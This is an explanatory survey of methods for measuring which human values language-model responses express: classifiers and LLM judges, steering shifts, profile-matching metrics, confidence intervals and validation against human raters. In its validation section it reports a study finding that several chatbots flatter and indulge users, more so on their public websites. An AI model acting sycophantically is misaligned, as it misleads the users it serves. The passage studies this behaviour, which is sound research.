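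ValueLlama is Llama-3-8B fine-tuned on items from 44 psychological questionnaires and on situations that a language model had labelled with values. Because the value's name is part of the input, ValueLlama can score values that were not in its training data. On 200 questionnaire items about 50 such values, it judged relevance correctly 90.0% of the time and support or opposition 91.5% of the time, compared with 79.8% and 87.5% for GPT-4 Turbo. Questionnaire items are unusually direct statements, so they are an easier test than advice from a chatbot. Four trained annotators checked 88 perceptions from blog posts and found that, on average, over 85% met each requirement, such as describing the author accurately.

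Ye and colleagues then applied four standard tests from psychology to 791 blogs:

- **Stability** asks whether a person's scores are consistent. In 86.6% of cases, a single perception pointed the same way as its author's average. This is less than it sounds, because about 80% of the scored perceptions supported the value in question, and each perception also contributes to the average it is compared with.
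- **Construct validity** was examined by mapping how the values varied together across bloggers. Related values mostly ended up near each other, as on the Schwartz circle, although the conservation group was further from the others than the theory predicts.
- **Concurrent validity** means agreement with an established measure, here the Personal Values Dictionary. For the ten values, the correlations between the two methods' scores for the same value ranged from 0.0004 to 0.14, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Ye and colleagues say these are "not strong" but in the expected direction. They are close to zero. The word list may well be the worse of the two measures, but in that case agreement with it wouldn't be evidence for GPV either.
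- **Predictive validity** was tested with gender. Men and women scored higher on the values that earlier surveys had linked to each.

The results for language models look better. Across 17 models, GPV scores for neighbouring Schwartz values tended to rise together, while scores for opposing values tended to move apart. Questionnaire scores were positively correlated for almost all pairs of values, probably because some models agree with most statements. GPV scores also predicted which of two models scored as safer on an outside benchmark 85.6% of the time, compared with 56.7% for questionnaires. But each run tested only four models, and the 85.6% comes from the value system that predicted best; with Schwartz values, accuracy was 73%.

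The circular pattern may reflect ValueLlama's training rather than the values in the 17 models' answers. Ye and colleagues suggest that ValueLlama learned in training how values relate to each other and used this to give more coherent scores, which they count as a strength. But an evaluator that has learned that power and benevolence conflict may score them in opposite directions whatever the text contains.

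### ValueFlow and the measurement of intensity

None of these methods measures strength well, since the probability that a text supports tradition isn't the same as how strongly it does so. Language-model judges also disagree when asked to rate strength directly. *VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) had several models rate texts from -10 to 10 for each Schwartz value, and the highest and lowest ratings of the same text differed by 7.1 points on average. For 48% of texts, the models disagreed about whether the score was positive or negative. They agreed much better about which of two texts expressed a value more strongly, so *VALUEFLOW* builds its scores from comparisons.

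The first step was a database of texts with known intensities. For each value, Kim and colleagues took 10,000 texts from existing datasets, favouring those already labelled with the value and balancing support against opposition. Language models compared the texts, mostly in pairs, and a statistical method called the Plackett-Luce model turned the results into scores. For a pair, it assumes that

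P(A ranks above B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

where a and b are the intensities of the two texts. If a is greater than b by 1, A should win about 73% of the time. The method finds the intensities that best explain all the observed comparisons, and Kim and colleagues then rescaled them to run from -10 to 10.

Seven language models checked the scores for plausibility, and a person reviewed an item only if at least two of them flagged it. The final score for such an item combined the human rating with the original score. All other scores came from the models alone, so an error that the models shared could pass without human review.

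To score a new response, a judge ranks it with five texts from the database that range from most supportive of the value to most opposed. It does this three times with different texts, and the program works out the response's score from its rankings against these texts, whose scores are already known. The bakery reply would probably score below zero for tradition, but above texts that mock family customs outright.

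Ranking reduced the average gap between models from 7.1 points to 2.8. It also reduced the share of texts that some models scored as positive and others as negative, from 48% to 29%. In a study with 25 people, the database scores differed from human ratings by 1.4 points on average, while direct ratings by four individual models differed by 2.1 to 4.2. When people chose the stronger of two texts, they agreed with the database 85.3% of the time.

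The scores have limits that matter for induced values. Each value has its own scale, so a 6 for tradition and a 6 for security don't mean equal strength. Ranking also gives every response a position, including responses unrelated to the value. Many of the comparison texts are single sentences, such as one about a boy who wants to impress his parents at baseball, and a judge may find it hard to rank these against three paragraphs of advice.

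### Choosing between a classifier and a judge

A trained classifier takes little compute to run and gives the same text the same score each time, as long as its weights stay the same. Scoring 10,000 responses on ten values takes 100,000 passes through a small model that a research group can run itself. With ValueFlow's settings, the same job takes 300,000 calls to a much larger judge model. If a company owns the judge, the company may also change or withdraw it, which makes scores from different years hard to compare.

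A judge is much easier to redirect than a classifier. A developer who decides that honesty should include admitting mistakes can add a sentence to the judge's prompt, but would need new labels to retrain a classifier. CLAVE needs fewer labels, but it calls a large model for every response, as a judge does. The case for classifiers may also have weakened since these tests, because the prompted models that classifiers beat were from 2023 and 2024.

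A classifier also repeats its mistakes, as the fine-tuned Llama did on the "regroup" paraphrase. A classifier trained on an assistant's own answers is probably the better choice for checking a fixed value across many similar responses, such as in daily checks on that assistant. A judge is the safer starting point when the value is newly defined or the responses are unlike anything in the training data, and a few hundred human labels will show whether it applies the definition correctly.

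## How do scores for single responses become a score for a model?

A developer who induces tradition in an assistant wants to know whether the assistant now expresses tradition in general, and no single labelled response can settle that. The usual starting point is a frequency, the share of responses in which the evaluator finds the value. If yᵢ is 1 when response i carries the label for value v and 0 when it doesn't, the frequency over n responses is

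F(v) = (y₁ + y₂ + ... + yₙ) / n

Suppose the assistant answers 200 test prompts after the induction and the judge finds tradition in 100 of the answers. The frequency is 50%, but this means little without the frequency before the induction. If the assistant had already expressed tradition in 96 of 200 answers, the induction did almost nothing, but if it had done so in only 10, the induction probably worked.

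### The shift from the baseline

The more useful number is therefore the difference between the two frequencies on the same prompts:

shift(v) = F(v) after induction - F(v) before induction

When responses have graded scores, the model's score is an average rather than a frequency. Kim and colleagues, for example, subtract the intensity of the model's default response from the intensity of its steered response.

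Subtraction also removes some of the evaluator's errors. A judge that wrongly labels responses as expressing tradition will raise both frequencies, but most of this error cancels out if it occurs equally often before and after. *Model vs. User* (2026), which studies value alignment in multi-turn conversations, bases its conclusions on comparisons with a baseline because its absolute scores depend on the test setup.

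The same shift in how often a value appears can represent different degrees of success. A value that already appears in 90% of responses can rise by at most 10 points. A rise from 90% to 98% adds the value to four-fifths of the responses that lacked it, while a rise from 20% to 28% adds it to only a tenth of them. A developer should therefore report the frequencies before and after the change, along with the shift.

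A shift can also hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose tradition appeared in 60 of 200 responses before induction and in 100 afterwards. Perhaps 40 responses gained the value and none lost it, or perhaps 90 gained it and 50 lost it. Abbo and Belpaeme keep these cases apart by comparing each test dialogue with the same dialogue after the model has added its response. They count gains, retains (present both times), losses and neutrals (absent both times), and combine them as

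score = gains + retains - losses - ½ neutrals

The weights penalise neutrals less than losses because some values don't apply to some texts. If the developer compares responses before and after induction in the same way, the score is 50 in the first case and 25 in the second. The weights are a choice, so the four counts are worth reporting too. Some gains and losses occur by chance when a model's answers vary from run to run. Running the unmodified model twice shows how many to expect.

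### When every value rises

The table below gives invented frequencies for an assistant before induction and for two versions in which a developer has induced tradition.

| Value | Before | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tradition (target) | 20% | 45% | 45% |
| Benevolence | 50% | 75% | 52% |
| Security | 30% | 55% | 38% |
| Self-direction | 40% | 65% | 30% |

The score for tradition rises by 25 points in both versions, but in version A so does the score for every other value. In version A, the induction may only have changed the responses in ways unrelated to tradition. It may have made them longer, so that they mention more considerations of every kind, or more emphatic, so that the judge finds values more easily.

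To detect this, the developer can calculate the off-target shift, which is the average shift of the values that nobody tried to induce. With K values and target t, it is

off-target shift = [sum of shift(v) over all v except t] / (K - 1)

This is 25 points for version A and 0 for version B. Pan, Barron and colleagues (2026), in *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment*, make the same comparison for pairwise judgements with a single measure, the net steering effect. It is the probability that a judge finds more of the target value in the steered response than in the unsteered one, minus the average of the same probability for the other values. If the target value is tradition, and the steered response wins 70% of comparisons on tradition and an average of 68% on the other values, the net effect is only 2 points.

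The average for version B is 0 because a fall of 10 points in self-direction cancels out rises of 2 and 8. Ignoring the signs gives an average change of 6.7 points. The signed average is better for detecting a general rise, and the unsigned average is better for detecting whether other values were disturbed. *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift* (2025) reports the average fluctuation of the other values along with the change in the target value.

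The changes in version B are roughly what the theory predicts, because security is close to tradition on the Schwartz circle and self-direction is opposite. *Steering Geometry* (2026) recommends checking whether steering preserves this structure as well as whether it reaches its target. A developer who wants tradition without any added security could still count the 8-point rise as a side effect.

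Subtracting the off-target shift from the target shift also loses information. A net figure of 25 points could mean that tradition rose by 25 while the other values did not change, or that tradition rose by 5 while the others fell by 20. *Model vs. User* acknowledges a similar limit in tracking the difference between two value scores, because the difference does not show which score changed.

If the developer asks for a particular strength, overshooting is also an error. In *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*, Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) split such errors into miscalibration and side effects. They measured properties of text such as length and reading difficulty, but the same arithmetic also suits value scores. Suppose a developer asks for tradition to go from 0.2 to 0.6 while self-direction stays at 0.5, and the model produces 0.5 for tradition and 0.2 for self-direction.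 Tradition fell short by 0.1 of the 0.4 requested, so miscalibration is 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. Self-direction moved by 0.3 when it should have stayed still, and the total distance moved was √(0.3² + 0.3²) = 0.42, so the side-effect score is 0.3 / 0.42 = 0.71.

### Matching a whole profile

Poole and Jahanbakhsh want each response to reflect the order and weight of a user's values, which is a harder target. Suppose the baker's daughter, who has to choose between the family bakery and a year on a research ship, fills in a values questionnaire. Four of her values bear on the choice, and the first row of the table shows their relative weights as percentages. The other rows show the weights a judge finds in three possible replies.

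| | Tradition | Self-direction | Benevolence | Stimulation | Spearman | Divergence | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her profile | 40 | 30 | 20 | 10 | | | |
| Reply A | 30 | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.8 | 0.010 | 0 |
| Reply B | 40 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 0.8 | 0.025 | 1 |
| Reply C | 28 | 26 | 24 | 22 | 1.0 | 0.027 | 1 |

Spearman correlation compares only the order of the values. Without ties, it is

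ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / [n(n² - 1)]

where n is the number of values and d is the difference between a value's rank in the profile and its rank in the reply. Reply A swaps her two most important values, so d is 1 for each of them and 0 for the rest. The correlation is 1 - 12/60 = 0.8.

Despite its high score of 0.8, reply A puts self-direction above tradition, so it probably tells her to take the ship when her own priorities favour the bakery. This is the error she would be most likely to notice. Reply B swaps her two least important values, which she might not notice at all, but it also scores 0.8 because Spearman correlation gives every rank the same weight. With only four values, 0.8 is also easy to reach by luck, since four of the 24 possible orders, or one in six, score at least that much.

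Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the weights themselves. If p is a value's share in the profile, q its share in the reply and m the average of the two, then

JS = ½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)

The result is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common. Reply A scores 0.010, almost a perfect match, because only ten percentage points moved. Reply B scores worse, at 0.025, even though its swap is harmless, because ten points is a larger change relative to shares of 10 and 20 than to shares of 30 and 40. Unlike the Spearman correlation, divergence depends on how strongly she prefers tradition. If her weights were 60, 20, 15 and 5, swapping the first two would give a divergence of 0.151, while the Spearman correlation would still be 0.8.

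Reply C shows why Poole and Jahanbakhsh use divergence. It puts her values in the right order, so its Spearman correlation is perfect, but it gives them nearly equal weight and scores worst of the three on divergence.

Top-k overlap compares only the k most important values, dividing the number in both top-k sets by the number in at least one. For k = 1, reply A scores 0 and the other two score 1, which matches what she would probably notice. For k = 2, reply A scores 1, because both sets contain the same two values and their order doesn't count. Top-1 overlap is crude, since a reply that put stimulation first would also score 0. But it is the only one of the three measures that correctly places reply A clearly below reply B, so it should accompany any average Spearman correlation.

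All three measures need a baseline, just as a frequency does, because an assistant that expresses benevolence by default will match benevolent users fairly well before anyone personalises it.

### Ties and irrelevant values

Judges that rate in whole numbers from 1 to 6 produce many ties. Poole and Jahanbakhsh give tied values their average rank, and for top-k overlap they keep every value tied at the cutoff. If a reply gets 5 for both tradition and self-direction, 3 for benevolence and 2 for stimulation, the first two each get rank 1.5. The Spearman correlation with the daughter's profile is then 0.95 and the top-1 overlap is ½.

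A reply that gets a 4 for all four values doesn't rank them, so its Spearman correlation is undefined. Leaving such replies out usually makes a model look better than counting them as 0. Top-3 overlap gives this reply 0.75 even though it ranks nothing, because all four values tie for the top three and three of those four are in her top three.

Calculating divergence requires a rule for turning ratings into shares. The simplest is to divide each rating by the total, but ratings of 6, 1, 1 and 1 then give 11% to each of three values that the reply doesn't express. Ratings of 4, 2, 2 and 2 produce the same shares as 2, 1, 1 and 1, so the shares don't show how strongly the reply expresses the values overall. Simple division also doesn't work for Poole and Jahanbakhsh's user profiles, which contain negative numbers because they measure each value against the person's own average. Divergences from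 two studies are comparable only if both used the same rule.

Most values are irrelevant to most questions. Even if the daughter cares deeply about protecting nature, a reply about the bakery shouldn't lose marks for leaving it out. Poole and Jahanbakhsh therefore score only the values that their classifier marks as relevant to the scenario. This is sensible, but they use the same classifier design to choose which values to steer towards, so a relevant value that it misses can be left out of both the advice and the test. The scores also don't reflect any irrelevant values that a reply brings in.

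The score also depends on how many values are left. Swapping the top two values in a ranking gives a Spearman correlation of 0.8 with four values but 0.998 with all 19, so an average over prompts with different numbers of relevant values combines scores on different scales.

Restricting the score to relevant prompts also changes frequencies. If 60 of 200 responses express tradition but tradition is relevant to only 100 of the prompts, the frequency is 30% over all prompts and could be up to 60% over the relevant ones. Responses to the irrelevant prompts are still worth counting separately, because they can show faults that the relevant prompts can't, such as praising tradition when someone asks for a train time.

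### Which prompts to test

A model-level score is an average over a particular set of prompts. If an assistant expresses tradition in 80% of answers about family and 10% of answers about work, a test with nine family questions for every work question gives 73%, and the reverse mix gives 17%. Both figures are correct, but neither supports a claim as broad as "the model expresses tradition".

Kim and colleagues spread this risk by taking 100 prompts from each of five existing collections. Arora and colleagues used requests to write about political issues, and framed each issue positively, negatively and neutrally so that the framing wouldn't favour particular values. Justice is still more relevant than humour to political issues, so a low frequency for humour may partly reflect the subject matter. Real conversations are closer to everyday use, but Chang and colleagues point out that they overrepresent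 common requests. A test built only from them may contain few cases where a user wants, say, both tradition and adventure.

### Many responses, few prompts

Suppose a developer runs each of 20 prompts 50 times, and 60% of the 1,000 responses express tradition. The textbook standard error, which measures how much the result would typically vary between repeats of the test, is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 1,000), or 1.5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from 57% to 63%.

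That interval is far too narrow if the developer wants to know about prompts in general, because answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which add a term for this resemblance:

SE² = SE₀² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ - s̄)(sⱼ - s̄)

SE₀ is the textbook standard error, n is the number of responses, and s̄ is the average score. The sum covers every pair of different responses to the same prompt, counted in both orders. When each prompt has m responses and their scores correlate at r, the standard error is about SE₀ × √[1 + (m - 1)r]. With m = 50 and r = 0.3, it is 6.1 points, and the interval is 48% to 72%. If responses to the same prompt always got the same verdict, the 1,000 responses would provide no more information than 20, one from each prompt.

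Prompts that present the same issue in different words are not independent. Arora and colleagues built 6,360 prompts from 212 issues, three framings and ten templates, so each issue appears in 30 prompts. Clustering the analysis by issue is safer than treating the prompts as 6,360 separate observations.

Repeating each prompt reduces only the randomness of the answers, while adding prompts also reduces the uncertainty from the choice of prompts. In an example from Miller, where prompts range evenly from certain failure to certain success, repetition can remove at most two-thirds of the variance (the square of the standard error). He also advises against lowering the model's temperature to get steadier scores. An assistant that expresses the value of tradition in 60% of its answers to a prompt might do so every time at temperature zero, which differs from the behaviour users will encounter.

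Using the same prompts before and after induction helps more, because the developer can calculate the difference for each prompt and the standard error of those differences. If each frequency has a standard error of 6 points and the prompts differ, the standard error of the shift is 8.5 points. If the prompts are the same and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.75, it is 4.2 points. A shift of 12 points could easily be chance in the first case but probably not in the second.

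In profile studies, many responses resemble each other because they share a scenario or a user. Poole and Jahanbakhsh account for this with a statistical model that gives each scenario and each user profile a separate adjustment, then estimates the effect of the steering method.

Testing many values also produces false alarms. If a developer tests 19 values at the usual 5% threshold and none has changed, about one will still seem to have shifted. The software library in *evalci* (2026) corrects for this when comparing several models by requiring stronger evidence as the number of comparisons grows. The same correction works for a list of off-target values. However, using more prompts doesn't correct the judge's own errors, and human labels are needed to estimate them.

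## How is an automatic score compared with human raters?

A validation study estimates an evaluator's errors by having people label some of the same texts and comparing the two sets of labels. The result depends on the evaluator, which texts the researchers sample, what they ask the raters, how they merge the answers and which statistic they report, so two careful studies of the same evaluator can produce quite different figures.

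### Precision, recall and kappa

Suppose a judge and a human rater each decide whether 100 responses express tradition.

| | Rater: present | Rater: absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: present | 80 | 10 | 90 |
| Judge: absent | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

If the rater's labels serve as the reference, 80 of the judge's 90 "present" labels are correct, and the judge found 80 of the 85 responses that carry the value:

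precision = 80 / (80 + 10) = 0.89

recall = 80 / (80 + 5) = 0.94

Raw agreement, the share of responses that get the same label from both, is (80 + 5) / 100 = 0.85. All three figures are high, but a program that labelled every response "present" would also score high, with a precision of 0.85, perfect recall and the same raw agreement. Its F1, which is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), would be 0.92, slightly higher than the judge's 0.91.

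Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ - pₑ) / (1 - pₑ)

Here pₒ is the raw agreement, and pₑ is the agreement that two independent raters would reach if they used each label as often as the judge and the rater did. The judge chose "present" 90% of the time and the rater 85%, so by chance they would both choose it in 0.90 × 0.85 = 76.5% of cases and both choose "absent" in 0.10 × 0.15 = 1.5%. That makes pₑ 0.78 and kappa 0.07 / 0.22, or about 0.32, compared with 0 for the program that always answers "present".

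Kappa is low because nearly every response carries the value, which leaves little room for agreement beyond chance. If the value appeared in about half of the responses, a raw agreement of 0.85 would give a kappa of about 0.70. The low kappa also reflects a real weakness, since the judge recognised only 5 of the 15 responses that lacked tradition. A developer looking for the answers where an induction failed needs those 15. The judge is much better for a developer who only wants the frequency, because its 10 false labels and 5 misses partly cancel out and its estimate of 90% is only five points too high. All four counts are therefore worth publishing.

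For graded scores, researchers usually report a correlation. Pearson's version is

r = Σ(xᵢ - x̄)(yᵢ - ȳ) / √[Σ(xᵢ - x̄)² × Σ(yᵢ - ȳ)²]

where xᵢ is the judge's score for response i, yᵢ is the human score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages. Unlike Spearman correlation, it uses the sizes of the scores as well as their order. But r is 1 whenever the points lie on a rising straight line, so a judge that rates every response exactly two points higher than people do gets a perfect correlation. The average difference between the two sets of scores would show this error.

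### Which responses the raters check

Raters do the least work when they see only the texts that the evaluator flagged. In the example, they would confirm 80 of the 90 flagged responses, which gives a precision of 80/90. The study can't calculate recall or kappa, because nobody checked the ten unflagged responses, which include the five that the evaluator missed.

The gap matters more when a value is rare. Suppose a judge flags 100 of 1,000 responses as expressing the value, and raters confirm 90 of them. The other 900 responses might include 10 more that express it, for a recall of 0.90, or 270 more, for a recall of 0.25, and checking only the flagged responses would not show which.

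Raters therefore need to check some unflagged responses too, and the researchers have to weight the results. Suppose raters find the value in 45 of 50 flagged responses and 5 of 50 unflagged ones. The 50 unflagged responses represent 900, so the judge probably missed about 90 in all, as many as it found, and recall is about 0.50. Without weighting, recall would appear to be 45/50, or 0.90. With only 50 unflagged responses checked, recall could plausibly be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7.

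Researchers often pick a varied sample to include enough of the rarer labels. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, used GPT-4o to judge whether chatbots flattered or indulged their users. They checked it on 100 responses chosen to cover four chatbots, different ways of accessing them and the range of the judge's scores. Such a sample tests the judge more thoroughly, but the precision and kappa measured on it don't apply directly to everyday use. If the tradition study had included 50 responses with the value and 50 without, a judge with the same error rates would have had a precision of 0.59 instead of 0.89.

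The comparison should also use new responses. If researchers revised the judge's prompt until its scores matched a set of human labels, agreement with those labels will overstate how well the judge matches human labels on other responses.

### What the raters are asked

Raters who see the judge's label first may just accept it, as the annotators who corrected GPT-4's labels for Value FULCRA may have done. Having other raters label the same responses without seeing the judge's labels would show how large this effect is. Klem and Peters showed their two raters only the user's message, the response and the scoring instructions, and did not tell them which model had written the response.

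The result also depends on whether raters accept a proposed label or choose among several. A rater asked "Does this reply express tradition?" can answer yes whenever there is some case for it. The bakery reply, which praised the family's tradition but recommended the ship, might get a yes for tradition, self-direction and benevolence. If the rater had to choose the value it expressed most, the answer would probably be self-direction, and a judge's label of "tradition" would count as wrong. Distractors, like the three that Arora and colleagues listed beside each target value, help to interpret a yes. If raters accept the distractors almost as often as the target, their acceptance of the target is little evidence that the judge labelled the reply correctly.

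Yes-or-no questions also cause a problem when both answers are defensible. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares forced choice, where raters pick one answer, with response sets, where they select every answer they find reasonable. Suppose 60% of raters find both "present" and "absent" reasonable for tradition in the bakery reply, and the other 40% accept only "absent". If the raters who accept both choose "absent" five times out of six when forced to pick, only 10% of all raters choose "present", although 60% find it reasonable. A judge that usually chooses "present" in such cases will seem to disagree with most people, even if it would select the same response sets as they would.

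Forced choices alone don't contain enough information to correct this. Guerdan and colleagues prove that, even if raters never make mistakes, researchers can't recover the response sets from forced choices unless the options cover every combination, for example by including a "maybe" that means both "yes" and "no".

Their case study shows how much the missing information can matter. Raters had each picked one toxicity label for online comments, but the dataset did not record how many of those who chose "not toxic" or "hard to say" would also have accepted "toxic". Assuming none would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the same decision as the raters on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. Assuming 40% would have, Claude Sonnet 3.5 matched the raters on 42% and Mistral Small on 100%. The published version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11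 rating tasks and nine commercial models. It finds that forced-choice validation can select a judge that performs 31% worse than the one selected with response sets.

### How many raters, and how their labels are merged

One rater per response is usually too few. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on a single rating differed from those of the whole simulated population on 30% of items. Moving from one rating to three improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics in natural language generation* (Wei, 2019) describes how machine translation researchers decide how many ratings to collect. They collect about 100 ratings for each of a few texts, find how many it takes for the average to closely match the average of the rest, and then collect that many for every other text.

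Most studies then merge the ratings into one reference label per text. A value counts as present if any rater found it (union), if all raters did (intersection), or if more than half did (majority). Taking the mean instead gives the share of raters who found the value, such as two-thirds when two of three did.

In the following invented study, a judge flagged 100 of 200 texts, and three raters labelled all of them.

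| Raters who found the value | Three | Two | One | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texts the judge flagged | 50 | 20 | 15 | 15 |
| Texts the judge did not flag | 5 | 10 | 25 | 60 |

The same labels produce three different results:

| Merging rule | Precision | Recall | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Union | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Majority | 0.70 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Intersection | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.45 |

Union gives the highest precision, even when the extra ticks are noise, because each added rater can turn a rejected label into an accepted one but never the reverse. If three raters each independently tick an absent value 20% of the time, at least one will tick it in 1 - 0.8³, or 49%, of texts. A judge whose labels were all wrong would have a precision of 0.49 under union, compared with 0.10 under majority and 0.01 under intersection.

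Merging by union also lowers recall, because it adds values that the judge missed. But a study that merges this way and checks only flagged texts would report the 0.85 without measuring the 0.68.

A single rater's vote is still worth counting in some cases. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) notes that when raters label hate speech, one sensitive rater, frequently from an underrepresented group, often notices what the majority missed. The same could apply to subtle deception. For an ordinary claim that an assistant expresses the value of tradition, the majority vote seems the better default. Researchers who publish the individual labels let readers apply another rule.

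### Agreement among people as a benchmark

A kappa of 0.32 is hard to interpret without knowing how well two people agree on the same responses. Klem and Peters report both, for three kinds of sycophancy:

| Behaviour | Two raters | First rater and judge | Second rater and judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation: affirming the user's view or conduct | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.27 |
| Indirectness: softening criticism or advice | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.22 |
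| Framing: accepting the user's account of events | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

For indirectness, the judge agreed with the first rater almost as well as the second rater did, so a better judge might not have scored much higher. For framing, the two raters agreed well with each other, but the judge agreed poorly with both. It found framing in 53% of responses, while the raters found it in 31% and 36%. Unclear responses don't explain the poor agreement, because the judge's kappa was still only 0.29 on the 83 responses where the raters gave the same label.

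Agreement between human raters can be a misleading benchmark if a study compares the judge with the raters' majority vote but compares the raters with each other in pairs. Suppose three raters and a judge each give the right yes-or-no label 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two raters then agree on 68% of responses. The majority vote is right on about 90%, so the judge agrees with it on about 74%. The judge seems to beat human agreement, although it is exactly as accurate as each rater.

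### Testing whether a judge can replace a rater

The alternative annotator test, or alt-test, by Calderon and colleagues makes a fairer comparison by measuring the judge and a rater against the same group of other people:

1. Set one rater aside. For each response, find the share of the remaining raters who gave the same label as the judge, and the share who gave the same label as the rater set aside.
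2. Calculate ρ(judge), the proportion of responses on which the judge's share is at least as high as the rater's, and ρ(rater), the proportion on which the rater's share is at least as high as the judge's. Ties count for both.
3. Test statistically whether ρ(judge) > ρ(rater) - ε. The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers.
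4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The test needs at least three raters, and 50 to 100 responses are usually enough. Because of the allowance, passing doesn't mean the judge is as good as the human raters. If an expert's ρ is 0.90 and the judge's is 0.75, the judge can still win with enough responses, because the difference is less than the allowance of 0.2.

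Very common ratings also cause problems for this comparison. In one dataset of summaries, the experts' majority rating for factual consistency was 5 out of 5 for 89% of the texts. Calderon and colleagues point out that a judge always returning 5 would pass, because it would tie with the human raters on nearly every text. They correct for this by weighting each text by the inverse of its majority label's frequency, so that the rare labels together count as much as the common ones. A test of a default value such as empathy would need the same correction.

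The alt-test also requires the same raters to label a shared set of responses, which is often impractical with crowd workers who each do a few. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove this requirement. Their test draws three human labels for each response, replaces one at random with the judge's label, and compares the agreement in the two panels. The measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but works with any number of raters. The test repeats this on many random resamples of the responses, and the judge passes if, in at least 95% of them,

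Rₘ - Rₕ + 0.1(1 - Rₕ) > 0

where Rₕ is the agreement in the all-human panel and Rₘ the agreement in the mixed one. If the humans' agreement is 0.60, for example, the mixed panel's must stay above 0.56.

In simulations with 100 responses, the test accepted 88% of judges that were more accurate than the raters and fewer than 5% of those less accurate. On real data, 18 models passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 when each model used its best prompt. Results varied widely by task, from every judge passing on the sentiment of restaurant reviews to none passing on persuasiveness. A developer therefore can't assume that a judge that passed for one value will pass for another.

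When human raters barely agree, the test becomes too easy to pass because its allowance grows with their disagreement. A judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when agreement is at least 0.2. A judge can also pass by matching the larger of two groups of raters while ignoring the smaller one, and only testing each group separately would reveal this. Both tests check whether the judge can stand in for one rater, so a developer who uses a passing judge alone on 10,000 responses gets labels of roughly one rater's quality, without the benefit of a majority vote.

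### Single responses and whole models

All of these measures concern single responses, but developers mostly use value scores to compare models or versions. An evaluator can be much better at one of these tasks than at the other. Wei gives the example of BLEU, which scores a machine translation by how many words and phrases it shares with a human one. For translation into English, BLEU's correlation with human ratings was above 0.9 for system averages but below 0.5 for single passages. Averaging largely cancels out the errors on individual passages.

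Random variation in a judge's scores cancels out in the same way. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured how inconsistent judges are when they score the same text again. This inconsistency lowers agreement on single responses but has little effect on a frequency calculated over thousands of them.

Errors that favour one version don't cancel out, even if they are rare. Suppose raters find tradition in 50 of 100 responses from version A and 55 of 100 from version B. If the judge wrongly adds five in version A and misses five in version B, it agrees with the raters on 95% of responses but puts the versions in the wrong order.

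To detect this, raters need to label responses from every version, and researchers should calculate the judge's error in each frequency separately. If the judge finds tradition in 30% of responses before an induction and 90% after, while raters find it in 20% and 85%, the judge overcounts by 10 points and then by 5. It therefore measures a shift of 60 points where the raters' labels give 65, which is close enough for most purposes. The main finding in Klem and Peters is that three of the four chatbots were more sycophantic on their public websites than when accessed through code, but the pooled agreement figures don't show whether the judge overcounted equally in both settings.

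To validate an evaluator's ranking of models, Wei recommends using at least five systems, since a correlation over fewer can't be statistically convincing. With only two, the correlation is always 1 or -1 unless there is a tie. The systems should also be varied. BLEU did badly on translation programs built from hand-written rules, and its correlation with human ratings rose when studies left those programs out. But a wide range can make ranking too easy. If the five models range from no induction to very strong induction, even a crude evaluator will probably rank them correctly, but it may still fail to distinguish two versions whose frequencies differ by five points.

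## How far do people agree on which values a text expresses?

Agreement between people on which values a text expresses is often low. This limits how well an evaluator can score against their labels, because it cannot agree with two people who name different values for the same answer.

In *Whose Values?*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2025) measured how far people agree on which values social media posts express. They gathered posts from the X feeds of 281 Americans and had 1,079 people rate 5,211 of the posts on all 19 Schwartz values, from 0 (not expressed) to 6 (strongly expressed). Each person rated 30 posts, and each post had a median of six raters. To save time, raters first marked the broad groups of values that a post expressed, then rated only the values in those groups. Before starting, they practised on four invented posts and had to get at least two of four test posts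 right.

Everyone who rated a post about invisible disabilities saw concern for all people in it, and nobody saw tradition. But they disagreed about humility. Some thought the post expressed it strongly, as a reminder to be modest when judging people, while others saw hardly any.

To measure agreement, Epstein and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between two sets of 19 ratings for the same post, then averaged over posts.

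| One person's ratings compared with | Average Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o without tuning | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the post's other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o tuned on high-consensus posts | 0.294 |
| The tuned model, adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

The researchers took 1,000 posts with more than six ratings each and tuned GPT-4o on the average ratings of the 600 that raters agreed on most. The tuned model's ratings then matched individuals' ratings about as closely as the average of eight or more people's ratings did. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the figure of 0.165 is weak evidence of how well current model judges perform.

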